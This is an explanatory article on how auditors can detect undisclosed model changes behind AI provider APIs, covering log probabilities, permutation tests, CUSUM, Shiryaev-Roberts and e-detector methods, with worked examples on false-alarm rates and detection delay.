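# Detecting undisclosed model changes from outside: sequential monitoring of an AI provider's API outputs

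## What a silent model swap is and what an auditor can observe

Most users of a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and charges for the output. The provider may have built the model or may only host someone else's. Either way, it can replace the model without changing its name or price. A silent model swap is a replacement of this kind that the provider does not disclose.

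Customers care about silent swaps because a swap can break software that worked the day before. Regulators also care because an approval or safety evaluation describes the model that was tested, and it stays in force after a swap even though the public is using a different model. To detect a swap from outside, an auditor keeps asking the same questions, stores the answers, and raises an alarm when new answers stop resembling the old ones. This is hard to do because a language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model, and because the provider has some control over who may query it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changing behaviour in 2023, when they gave ChatGPT the same tasks some months apart. The models they compared have since been retired.

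### From a request to an answer

An API (application programming interface) is the address and set of rules that one program uses to request something from another. A request to a language model's API names the model, includes a prompt and sets a few options. The model reads and writes in tokens. *Models & Pricing*, the price page of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, defines a token as "the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes", which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark.

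To produce the next token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The provider's software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. How strongly the draw favours the front-runner depends on an option called temperature. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability at temperature T is

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

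If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5, and nearly 1 at T = 0.1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention "temperature zero" means always choosing the highest-scoring token.

Here, an endpoint is one named model offered by one provider at one API address. The definition includes the provider because the same model can behave differently at two companies. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service puts a content filter in front of OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

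### Names that stay while models change

Some model names are aliases, which the provider may switch to a different model. Others are snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which are meant to refer to one fixed model. DeepSeek's *更新日志* (2026), the Chinese version of its change log, records ten models behind the alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months.

| Date of change | Model behind deepseek-chat |
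|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

In April 2026 DeepSeek moved the name again, to V4-Flash, and set a July date for retiring the name. DeepSeek logged each of these changes, so none was silent. But a program that called deepseek-chat throughout would have needed no edit, and its owner would have received no warning without reading the log. The intervals between changes ran from seven days to five months, so a monitor that took two weeks to detect a change would still have been gathering evidence about V3.1-Terminus when V3.2-Exp replaced it.

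A snapshot name is a firmer promise from the provider, but it doesn't prove which model is running. The provider sets the model name in an API response, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism for checking it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use. The closest they found was at Replicate, a hosting company that labels each deployment with a content hash, a string computed from the deployed files. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the deployment is bit-identical. That seems a little overstated, because a caller cannot recompute the hash from the model's answers and must still trust Replicate to serve the files that the hash denotes.

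### Four kinds of change

The most thorough change is to replace the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A provider can do this without changing the model's design. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the model served as deepseek-v4-flash with a new version. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the new version kept its predecessor's architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model follows instructions. A model of the same size should run at about the same speed, so response times would give an outsider little evidence of the change.

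A provider can also keep the same weights but quantize them, which means rounding each one to fewer bits. This saves memory and money and alters the outputs, often only slightly. Together AI, a hosting company, states that it serves OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a compressed format. Groq, another host, serves the same weights, but Abraham and Bucknall could not find a disclosure of the precision it uses.

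The provider can also leave the weights unchanged but rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions it places ahead of the user's text) or adjust a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. Such a change isn't always the company's decision. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

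Finally, routing determines which machine or model handles a request. A provider might send traffic to a lighter model during busy hours, spread it over a new kind of chip, or misdirect it by accident, as Anthropic did with some Claude requests in 2025.

Only some of these changes are model swaps in the strict sense, meaning new weights, quantized weights, or a redirect to another model. An outsider monitoring the outputs can see that something has changed before knowing what kind of change it was. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate the causes. They treat any systematic difference in the outputs as a change, because any such difference could spoil a research result or an application. That approach suits a software developer, but a regulator would probably want to know whether the model had changed or only the chips it runs on.

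### Disclosed and undisclosed

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when no disclosure ties the change to a named version and an effective date. By that definition, DeepSeek's model change in September 2026 was not silent. In a notice of 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) retired V4-Flash and said that requests for deepseek-v4-flash would temporarily go to its new model, V4.1-Flash. Customers who did not change their code thus moved to a model with a new architecture, but they could learn of the switch from the notice.

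The notice also said that from 14 September, requests for the larger V4 Pro would go to V4.1-Flash as well, at V4.1-Flash rates, until V4.1-Pro was ready. DeepSeek withdrew this plan on 11 September, citing demand from users, and said it would keep serving V4 Pro at unchanged prices, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). In the site's price table, a million output tokens at peak hours cost 27 yuan from V4 Pro and 8 yuan from V4.1-Flash. A provider that made the same redirect without disclosing it, and kept billing at the V4 Pro rate, would charge more than three times the list price for those tokens.

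The newer names work the same way as the old one. On 17 October, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash-1017, which produces shorter outputs than the previous version. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) lists it as the snapshot that DeepSeek serves under the name deepseek-flash.

A model swap makes an old safety evaluation stale whether or not it is disclosed, but disclosure lets the regulator know to order new tests. Without it, regulators do as Chauvin and colleagues describe, assessing compliance once at the start and assuming that the API continues to serve the same model. Sometimes outsiders cannot match the evaluation to the deployed model even at launch. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated snapshots, and Abraham and Bucknall could not establish from the report which snapshot produced the published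 figures. They also scored nine developers and found none that let an outsider trace an API response to the corresponding evaluation.

### What an outsider can see

How small a change an auditor can detect depends heavily on what the endpoint returns. At minimum, it returns text. If it returns only text, each answer is a single draw from the model's probabilities, and the auditor has to estimate those probabilities by repeating the request many times, as one estimates a coin's bias by tossing it.

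Some APIs also return log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, computed at temperature 1. A logprob of −1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.37. Logprobs let the auditor read these probabilities directly, with some noise, instead of estimating them from sampled outputs. APIs that offer logprobs return only the highest few. Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% returned logprobs, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. These included all the available xAI models, several from OpenAI and many openly released ones. Providers have a reason to withhold logprobs, because researchers have used them to work out proprietary details such as the width of a model's internal layers.

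An auditor has the fullest access when it holds a trusted copy of the weights, either published by the developer or obtained by a regulator at the time of approval. The auditor can then run the approved model privately, on any prompt and as often as needed, and read the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

A trusted copy also gives the auditor something that logprobs do not, a reference sample known to come from the approved model. Every comparison needs such a sample. Without a copy, the auditor has to collect it from the provider's API and assume that the approved model was answering at the time. If the provider had already made the swap, the sample would come from the wrong model and later outputs would match it. A smaller problem with using a copy is that the auditor's machines will not reproduce the provider's arithmetic exactly.

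### Why identical requests get different answers

On real services, the same prompt can return different text at temperature zero even when the model hasn't changed, although the draw at that setting should involve no chance. An auditor therefore can't reliably detect a swap by saving one answer and comparing it with the next, character by character.

One cause is batching, in which providers process many customers' requests together to use their chips efficiently. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and the size of the batch can change that order. As Chauvin and colleagues explain, most of the underlying software gives identical results for identical batches, but outsiders can't control which other requests are in the batch. Another cause is mixed hardware, since successive requests may go to different kinds of GPU,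 the processors that run these models. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the logprob of a given token fluctuated around a steady average.

Differences this small usually don't change the text. But when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, the differences can reverse their order. Each token depends on those before it, so one reversal can change the rest of the answer. A character-by-character check would therefore raise false alarms. It would also miss real changes, because a lightly retrained model may well answer easy questions word for word as before. An exact-match check is also useless for logprobs, because they hardly ever match to the last digit even if the model hasn't changed.

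### Comparing two samples

An auditor can get around this by comparing distributions of outputs instead of single answers. A two-sample test measures how surprising the observed difference between two sets of outputs would be if both came from the same distribution.

Suppose an auditor sends one prompt four times in January and four times in March, and records the logprob of one token each time. (The figures are invented.) The January readings are −0.99, −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02, and the March readings are −1.03, −1.04, −1.05 and −1.06, so the averages differ by 0.04. If nothing changed between the two dates, every division of the eight readings into two groups of four was equally likely. Of the 70 such divisions, only the observed one and the one that swaps the two months' readings give a difference as large as 0.04. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large when nothing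 has changed, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. Chauvin and colleagues use this procedure, called a permutation test, with the difference averaged over all the tokens that the API returns.

The auditor fixes a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and declares a change when the p-value falls below it. A threshold of 0.05 caps the probability of a false alarm, meaning a declared change where there was none, at 5% for each test. The auditor can also miss a real change. If one pair of readings in the example were exchanged, so that −1.03 fell in January and −1.01 in March, the p-value would rise to 8/70, or 0.11, and the auditor would declare no change even if the provider had swapped the model in February. Taking more readings makes misses less likely, while a stricter threshold makes them more likely. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the model is unchanged. That chance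 depends on how often this provider changes its models, which the test does not measure.

In the example, the fall in the average logprob from −1.005 to −1.045 means that the token's probability dropped from about 36.6% to 35.2%. Without logprobs, an auditor would have to count how often the token appeared in the text, and would need roughly 17,500 answers on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

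The calculation assumes that, without a change, each reading was equally likely to come on either date. Four readings from one quiet hour on one group of chips would violate that assumption, so an auditor does better to spread requests over the day. Repeating the test causes a more serious problem, because an auditor who runs a fresh test every hour at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about one false alarm a day from each endpoint, even if the provider never changes anything.

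## How a sequential changepoint test works

A sequential changepoint test keeps one running score. Each new answer moves the score up or down, and the auditor raises an alarm when it reaches a level fixed in advance. An hourly test ignores all the earlier hours, and one hour of data seldom shows a small change. Tightening the hourly test's threshold could stop its daily false alarms but would not solve this problem. Statisticians developed the sequential method for factories, where inspectors wanted to know as soon as possible that a machine had gone out of adjustment.

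### Run length and delay

Suppose an auditor sends the same prompt to an endpoint once an hour. The approved model answers with token A half the time. One day the provider swaps the model, and the new one answers A with probability 0.9. (The figures are invented, and the rest of this section uses them.)

The changepoint, ν, is the number of answers that arrive before the swap. The auditor doesn't know ν, which is infinite if the provider never swaps the model. The auditor's rule determines an alarm time N, and the decision to stop at a given hour may depend only on the answers received by then.

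The average run length (ARL) is the expected value of N when ν is infinite. A test with an ARL of ten years, or 87,600 hourly answers, can still raise a false alarm much sooner. In many standard tests, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a false alarm with this ARL is about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years.

Detection delay is N − ν, the number of answers between the swap and the alarm. Its average depends on when the swap happens and on what the auditor saw beforehand, so statisticians use worst cases. The two usual definitions are

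Pollak's delay = the largest value, over all ν, of E[N − ν | N > ν]

Lorden's delay = the largest value, over all ν and all possible earlier answers, of E[max(N − ν, 0) | the first ν answers]

Pollak's version of the detection delay assumes the swap happens at the worst moment but averages over the answers before it, counting only cases where no alarm has been raised yet. Lorden's version also assumes the least helpful earlier answers, so it is always at least as large as Pollak's. Lorden's version matters here because a provider might, by chance or on purpose, make its swap just when the auditor's score is lowest.

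### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts

Both classic tests use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an answer under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, an A has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and any other answer has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. To compare "the swap happened just before hour k" with "no swap", the auditor multiplies the ratios from hour k to the present.

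Since k is unknown, the auditor has to consider every possible value. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, takes the largest of these products. The Shiryaev-Roberts test adds them all up. Neither requires the auditor to store old answers, because each score follows from the previous one. If Lₙ is the ratio for the nth answer,

CUSUM: Cₙ = Lₙ × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1)

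Shiryaev-Roberts: Rₙ = Lₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1)

and both scores start at zero. Here are eight hours of answers:

| Hour | Answer | Ratio | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | other | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | other | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 4 | A | 1.8 | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| 5 | A | 1.8 | 3.24 | 6.05 |
| 6 | A | 1.8 | 5.83 | 12.69 |
| 7 | A | 1.8 | 10.50 | 24.64 |
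| 8 | other | 0.2 | 2.10 | 5.13 |

At hour 2 the CUSUM score is the previous score, 1.80, times that hour's likelihood ratio, 0.2, which gives 0.36. At hour 4 the previous score, 0.20, is below 1, so it is replaced with 1 and the first three hours no longer affect the result. By hour 7 the score is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, which is the evidence for a swap just before hour 4. The Shiryaev-Roberts score at hour 4 is 1.8 × (0.31 + 1) = 2.36. This is higher than the CUSUM score of 1.8 for the same hour because it also counts the other possible starting hours.

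One answer other than A cancels the evidence from nearly three A's. With an alarm threshold of 87,600, Shiryaev-Roberts needs 18 A's in a row from a fresh start to raise an alarm, and CUSUM needs 20. The old model has a one in 262,144 chance of giving all A's in any given 18 answers.

The floor of 1 in the CUSUM formula limits the worst-case delay. Each hour's update starts from a score of at least 1, however long the old model has been running, so a swap after five years is no harder to catch than one on the first day. When the auditor knows both distributions exactly, CUSUM has the smallest Lorden delay of any test with the same ARL, as George Moustakides proved in 1986.

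But an auditor knows neither distribution exactly. It can estimate the old one from a reference sample, but the new one belongs to a model it has never seen, and a wrong guess can make the test nearly useless. Suppose the auditor assumes the new model answers A with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.55. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.59 for an A and −1.61 for anything else, so its average after the swap is 0.55 × 0.59 − 0.45 × 1.61, or about −0.40. The score tends to fall even though the model has changed. It drifts upward only if the new probability is above 0.73, and the test cannot detect a model that answers A less often than before. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022), a tutorial on these methods, describes the need to specify both distributions exactly as CUSUM's known drawback.

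### Betting against "no change"

A more flexible approach treats the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and stakes all of it on each answer, at odds that would be fair if the model had not changed. In the example, the likelihood ratio sets the payoff. An A multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.2, so under the old model the expected multiplier is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. Auditors cannot expect to profit from fair bets, no matter how they choose when to stop. If the money still grows a lot, the odds were probably wrong, which means the model has probably changed.

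The auditor's running wealth is an e-process, a sequence of non-negative numbers Eₙ, each computed from the data so far, whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a. A bet can use a likelihood ratio or any other multiplier whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 under every distribution the auditor counts as "unchanged". The auditor can therefore work with a class of possible old distributions. A test of whether a certified model still behaves as it did uses the same kind of bet.

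A single e-process is a poor monitor of an endpoint that may run unchanged for years, because an auditor who keeps betting on a change that hasn't happened loses nearly all their wealth. Under the old model, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.51 an hour on average. If the swap comes after 100 hours, the auditor will need about 139 more hours of winning to get back to one unit, and if it comes after a year, recovery is unrealistic.

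### The e-detector

The auditor can fix this by starting a new bet every hour. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, proposed adding up e-processes that begin at successive times, so that one of them has always just started when the change comes. With likelihood-ratio bets, the sum equals the Shiryaev-Roberts score. The "+ 1" in its recursion is the new unit the auditor stakes each hour.

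By hour n the auditor has put in n units, and fair bets return on average no more than they cost. Shin and colleagues use this as their definition. An e-detector is a non-negative score M, computed from the data so far, that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every distribution in the "unchanged" class. Taking the largest of the e-processes instead of their sum also gives an e-detector, because the largest cannot exceed the sum.

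The false-alarm guarantee follows from the definition. Let N be the first time that M reaches 1/a. M is at least 1/a when the alarm sounds, so E[M_N] ≥ 1/a. Setting τ = N in the definition gives E[N] ≥ E[M_N], so E[N] ≥ 1/a. With no change, E[N] is the ARL, so the ARL is at least 1/a. (If there is some chance that the alarm never sounds, the ARL is infinite and the bound still holds.) For an ARL of at least ten years, the auditor sets the threshold 1/a to 87,600, without simulation or large-sample approximations.

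CUSUM with this threshold has a longer ARL than the auditor asked for and detects changes later than Shiryaev-Roberts. An auditor who knows the old distribution well can calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts for all other auditors.

An e-detector also limits early false alarms, which a requirement on the ARL alone does not. A rule that raised an alarm in the first hour half the time, and otherwise waited twenty years, would have an ARL of ten years. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proved that an e-detector with threshold b has a probability of at most t/b of raising a false alarm by time t. With b = 87,600, that is at most 0.8% in the first 30 days and 10% in the first year. This protection seems too important to leave out of a regulator's specification, because a test could meet a required ARL and still often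 raise a false alarm in its first week.

### An unknown new model

An auditor who doesn't know how the new model will behave might run ten e-detectors, each built for a different new probability of A, some above 0.5 and some below, and average their scores. The average is also an e-detector, because averaging both sides of the defining inequality leaves it true, so the threshold stays at 87,600 and the ARL guarantee still holds.

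Averaging the scores makes detection somewhat slower. The detector best suited to the change must reach 876,000 to raise the average of the ten to 87,600 by itself. On a logarithmic scale that is a small increase, adding log 10 ≈ 2.3 to log 87,600 ≈ 11.4 (natural logarithms). Taking the maximum of the ten scores instead would avoid the extra delay but break the guarantee, because it picks the detector after seeing the results.

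Shin and colleagues choose the bets and their weights so that a modest number of bets covers a range of possible changes. If the auditor cannot name a range, their method slowly adds new bets. They tried it on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018, treating an average margin of −1 or worse as "unchanged" and looking for an average above +1. Their only assumption about how margins vary was that no game would be decided by more than 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

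### How long a real change takes to show

After a swap, the logarithm of a well-chosen bet rises on average by a fixed amount per answer. That amount is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution Q from the old distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a change from 0.5 to 0.9,

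KL = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

The logarithm of the bet that starts just after the swap begins at 0 and rises by an average of 0.368 an hour. It must reach log 87,600 ≈ 11.38 to raise the alarm on its own. By Wald's identity, a standard result about sums that stop at a random time, the expected number of steps times the average step equals the expected total when the sum stops. The last step can overshoot the threshold by at most log 1.8 ≈ 0.59, so the expected delay is at most (11.38 + 0.59)/0.368, or about 33 hours. The older bets can only make the alarm come sooner, because none of them can be worth less than zero, so the bound holds whatever answers came before the swap.

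Ignoring the overshoot gives the usual rule:

delay ≈ log(ARL) / KL(Q‖P)

In the example, the delay is about 31 hours. If the swap moves the probability from 0.5 to only 0.55, the divergence is 0.0050 and the delay is about 2,270 hours, or 95 days. This shift is an eighth as large but takes more than 70 times as long to detect, because for small shifts the divergence grows with the square of the shift.

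No test can do much better when the ARL is very long. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives a fairly intuitive proof. If the ARL is at least γ, some stretch of f answers must have at most an f/γ chance of a false alarm, given none before it. Suppose the swap comes at the start of that stretch. An alarm there has at most an f/γ chance under the old model, so it can become likely under the new one only if the likelihood ratio reaches roughly γ/f, which takes about log(γ)/KL answers.

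The delay depends on the ARL only through its logarithm, so a much longer ARL adds relatively little delay. Raising the ARL from ten years to a hundred adds about 6 hours for the large change and 19 days for the small one. This helps an auditor who has to limit the total number of false alarms across many endpoints. Sending more probes shortens the delay substantially. With 24 an hour instead of one, and the same ten-year ARL, the delay for the small change drops from 95 days to about 5, provided that the answers within an hour are independent.

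The rule overestimates the detection delay for small changes at an ARL of ten years. Wang and Xie's analysis of CUSUM shows that its ARL is a constant times the threshold, and the constant is large when the two distributions are close. An auditor who knew that the probability would move from exactly 0.5 to exactly 0.55 could therefore use a threshold of a few hundred and expect to catch the swap in about six weeks. Auditors won't know this in advance, so 95 days is a sensible, if cautious, figure for planning. For the large change, the same correction shortens the delay by only a few hours.

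### What the guarantee assumes

The ARL guarantee requires only that the bets be fair before the swap, meaning that each hour's expected multiplier, given all the earlier answers, is at most 1. It assumes nothing about the new model or when the swap happens.

Dependence between answers can break this. Suppose the provider's software stored the answer to a repeated prompt and returned it for a day. A would still come up half the time in the long run, but half the days would consist of 24 A's in a row, and the Shiryaev-Roberts score passes 87,600 after 18 in a row. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models generally produce dependent streams, since users react to earlier answers and each conversation builds on its earlier turns. An auditor who sends a fixed prompt in a fresh conversation each time avoids most of that dependence,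 but not what caching or shared hardware causes. For less orderly data, such as free text from real use, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) extends e-detectors by relaxing the requirement that each bet be fair given the past.

A test can also detect only changes that affect what it measures. If the new model also answers this prompt with A half the time, the divergence is zero and the detection delay is infinite, however much the model differs on other prompts. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, calls this representation blindness and proves that no test based on the measured feature can detect such a change at a rate above its own false-alarm rate. The auditor can guard against this only by choosing better prompts.

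### An old distribution known only from a sample

So far the auditor has known that the approved model answers A with probability 0.5, but in practice it has to estimate this probability from a reference sample. Suppose 45 of 100 reference answers are A. An error at least this large, in either direction, occurs in more than a third of such samples. The auditor now takes 0.45 as the old probability, so the unchanged model, still at 0.5, appears to have changed slightly. The divergence of 0.5 from 0.45 is again 0.0050. A detector able to find small increases will therefore raise a false alarm after about 95 days, instead of the ten years it was designed for.

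Estimation error still matters with larger reference samples. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) simulated a CUSUM that would have an average run length (ARL) of 100 if the old average were known. When they estimated the average from past data, the true ARL varied widely from one reference sample to the next, and it still varied substantially with 1,000 past observations. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) describes a worse case from Hawkins and Olwell's textbook, a realistic example in which estimating the variance put the true ARL off by a factor of about 100.

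Gandy and Kvaløy found that adjusting the threshold until the ARL is right on average over all possible reference samples makes matters worse. A few samples produce very long run lengths and pull the average up, so the adjustment lowers the threshold and creates more short runs. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) contains a similar warning that early false alarms can become more likely even as the average run length increases. An auditor has only one reference sample and uses it for the life of the monitor, so the relevant ARL is the one for that sample.

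Gandy and Kvaløy's solution is to raise the threshold, using bootstrapping to decide by how much. They draw many artificial reference samples from the real one, calculate how far off the threshold would be for each, and add enough margin to cover, say, 90% of them. In their simulations, this achieved an ARL of at least 100 with about the intended probability, and detection took only modestly longer.

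E-detectors solve this more directly by widening the "unchanged" class. For yes-or-no data, Shin and colleagues assume only that, before the change, the probability of a "yes" given the past never exceeds some limit p₀, though it may vary below that limit. An auditor with a sample average of 0.5 might set the limit at 0.53 and average in a second detector for decreases. The delay then depends on the divergence of the new distribution from the nearest member of the class. Ram and Ramdas proved that, for very long ARLs, no test can achieve a shorter delay.

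Conformal methods don't require the auditor to specify the old distribution. They score each new answer and rank its score among the earlier ones. If the answers are independent and nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the auditor can bet against that. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, built e-detectors of this kind that achieve the log(ARL)/KL delay in the limit, even with both distributions unknown. Like a reference sample collected from the API, these methods cannot reveal a swap made before monitoring began.

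### An old distribution that varies with the time of day

More data doesn't help if the pre-change distribution itself varies over time. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics problem to a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. There was no long-term drift, but regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages, with a swing of 0.14 from peak to trough. They suggest that the provider may handle heavy traffic in ways that affect quality, such as routing requests to quantized models, but they couldn't check this.

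The evidence for a daily rhythm is indirect. The data showed no 24-hour cycle, but did show cycles of about 21 and 31 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret these as a daily pattern that differs between weekdays and weekends, although their explanation predicts cycles of 21 and 28 hours. The study also tested only one model on one problem. Still, an auditor would be unwise to assume that an endpoint behaves the same at noon and at midnight.

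If the probability of A swung by as much, between 0.43 and 0.57, an auditor who collected the whole reference sample at the low point would estimate the old probability as 0.43. The average under hourly monitoring would then be 0.5, and the test would raise a false alarm after about 48 days, no matter how large the reference sample was.

A test can handle a known cycle by using a separate old distribution for each phase. *Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Detecting Changes in Statistically Periodic Random Processes* (2019) does this with Periodic-CUSUM, which compares each observation with the old and new distributions for its phase, and shows that the test is optimal for very long ARLs. But for a weekly cycle, an auditor who probes hourly would have to estimate 168 old distributions, each from one answer a week.

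The alternative is to set the limit of the "unchanged" class at the top of the cycle. By the delay rule, the three choices of class compare as follows:

| What the auditor assumes about the old probability | Delay if it rises to 0.9 | Delay if it rises to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 31 hours | 95 days |
| At most 0.53 | 35 hours | 19 months |
| At most 0.57 | 43 hours | No reliable detection |

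A wide class makes little difference when the change is large, but no test can reliably detect a change that stays inside the class. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, proved that when answers are independent and early false alarms are kept under control, reliable detection requires some pattern in a finite run of answers that is more probable under the new model than under every old distribution the auditor allows. If the auditor already accepts anything up to 0.57, a steady 0.55 produces no such pattern.

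## Setting a false-alarm budget over years and across endpoints

If an auditor ran an ordinary two-sample test every hour, at a threshold of 0.05, on each of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, they would get about 227 false alarms a day even if no provider changed anything. A sequential test with a long ARL would avoid most of these. But the ARL is only the average time to a false alarm on one endpoint. A regulator also needs to know how likely a false alarm is during the life of an approval, and how many to expect across a whole market.

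### Three promises about false alarms

An auditor can guarantee a minimum ARL, or limit the chance of a false alarm either within a set period or ever. Song lists these as the common criteria for online monitoring. The table applies them to the running example, in which a swap moves the probability of answer A from 0.5 to 0.9, or to 0.55 for a small change. The swap comes near the end of the fifth year, and N is the hour of the first alarm.

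| Promise if nothing changes | Formula | Delay, large change | Delay, small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL of at least ten years | E[N] ≥ 87,600 | 31 hours | 95 days |
| At most a 5% chance within five years | P(N ≤ 43,800) ≤ 0.05 | 37 hours | 114 days |
| At most a 5% chance ever | P(N < ∞) ≤ 0.05 | 68 hours | 207 days |

With an ARL of ten years, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first year and 39% over a five-year approval, and it approaches 100% the longer the monitor runs. These figures treat the time to a false alarm as exponential, which *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) proved is nearly correct for tests such as Shiryaev-Roberts when the threshold is high.

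Limiting the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period has little downside. An e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm by time t, so the auditor sets the threshold by dividing the length of the period by the permitted chance. For a 5% chance over five years (43,800 hours), the threshold is 43,800/0.05 = 876,000, the same as for an ARL of a hundred years. Ramdas proved that the bound still holds if the auditor decides when to stop monitoring based on the answers, with the expected stopping time in place of t. The auditor can also count answers instead of hours, which suits a monitor that runs unevenly or pauses for a month.

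The fixed-period guarantee no longer holds after the period ends. If an auditor keeps the monitor running at the same threshold, the chance of a false alarm climbs towards one. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) gives this as the reason a constant threshold fails when nobody knows in advance how long monitoring will last, and proposes a threshold that rises with time.

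### Spending a lifetime budget

The auditor can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by changing the stakes instead of the threshold. The Shiryaev-Roberts test puts one new unit of play money on a fresh bet every hour, so the total stake grows without limit. The auditor can instead divide a single unit among all possible starting hours, with the bet that starts at hour k getting a share sₖ and the shares adding up to 1. The auditor's wealth, including money not yet staked, is then an e-process, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the model is unchanged.

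Shares proportional to 1/k² work, because the sum of 1/k² over all k is finite (π²/6, or about 1.645). The share for hour k is then 0.61/k², and the score follows from the previous one much as before:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

The auditor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which applies this recursion to deployed prediction models, uses shares of 1/(k(k+1)) because they sum to 1.

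A bet with a smaller stake takes longer to bring the total to 20. The bet that starts after five years, at hour 43,800, has a share of about one three-billionth, so it must multiply by about 63 billion to reach 20 by itself. The natural logarithm of 63 billion is 24.9, and the logarithm of the bet's value grows by 0.368 an hour, so this takes about 68 hours. A bet that starts after one year would take 59 hours, and one that starts after ten years would take 71. The delay grows with the age of the monitor because the shares must add up to 1 over an endless series of hours, so later shares must eventually shrink towards zero.

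Shares of 1/k² shrink faster than they need to, putting more than 97% of the budget on the first day, when a swap is no more likely than on any other day. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses shares proportional to 1/(k(1 + log k)²), which would cut the delay in detecting a swap after five years to about 52 hours. An auditor could also use shares of 1/(k(k+1)), start the count at k = 8,761 as if the monitor had already run for a year, and scale the shares up to add to 1. It would then take about 43 hours to catch a swap after five years, but 33 hours instead of about 10 to catch one on the first day.

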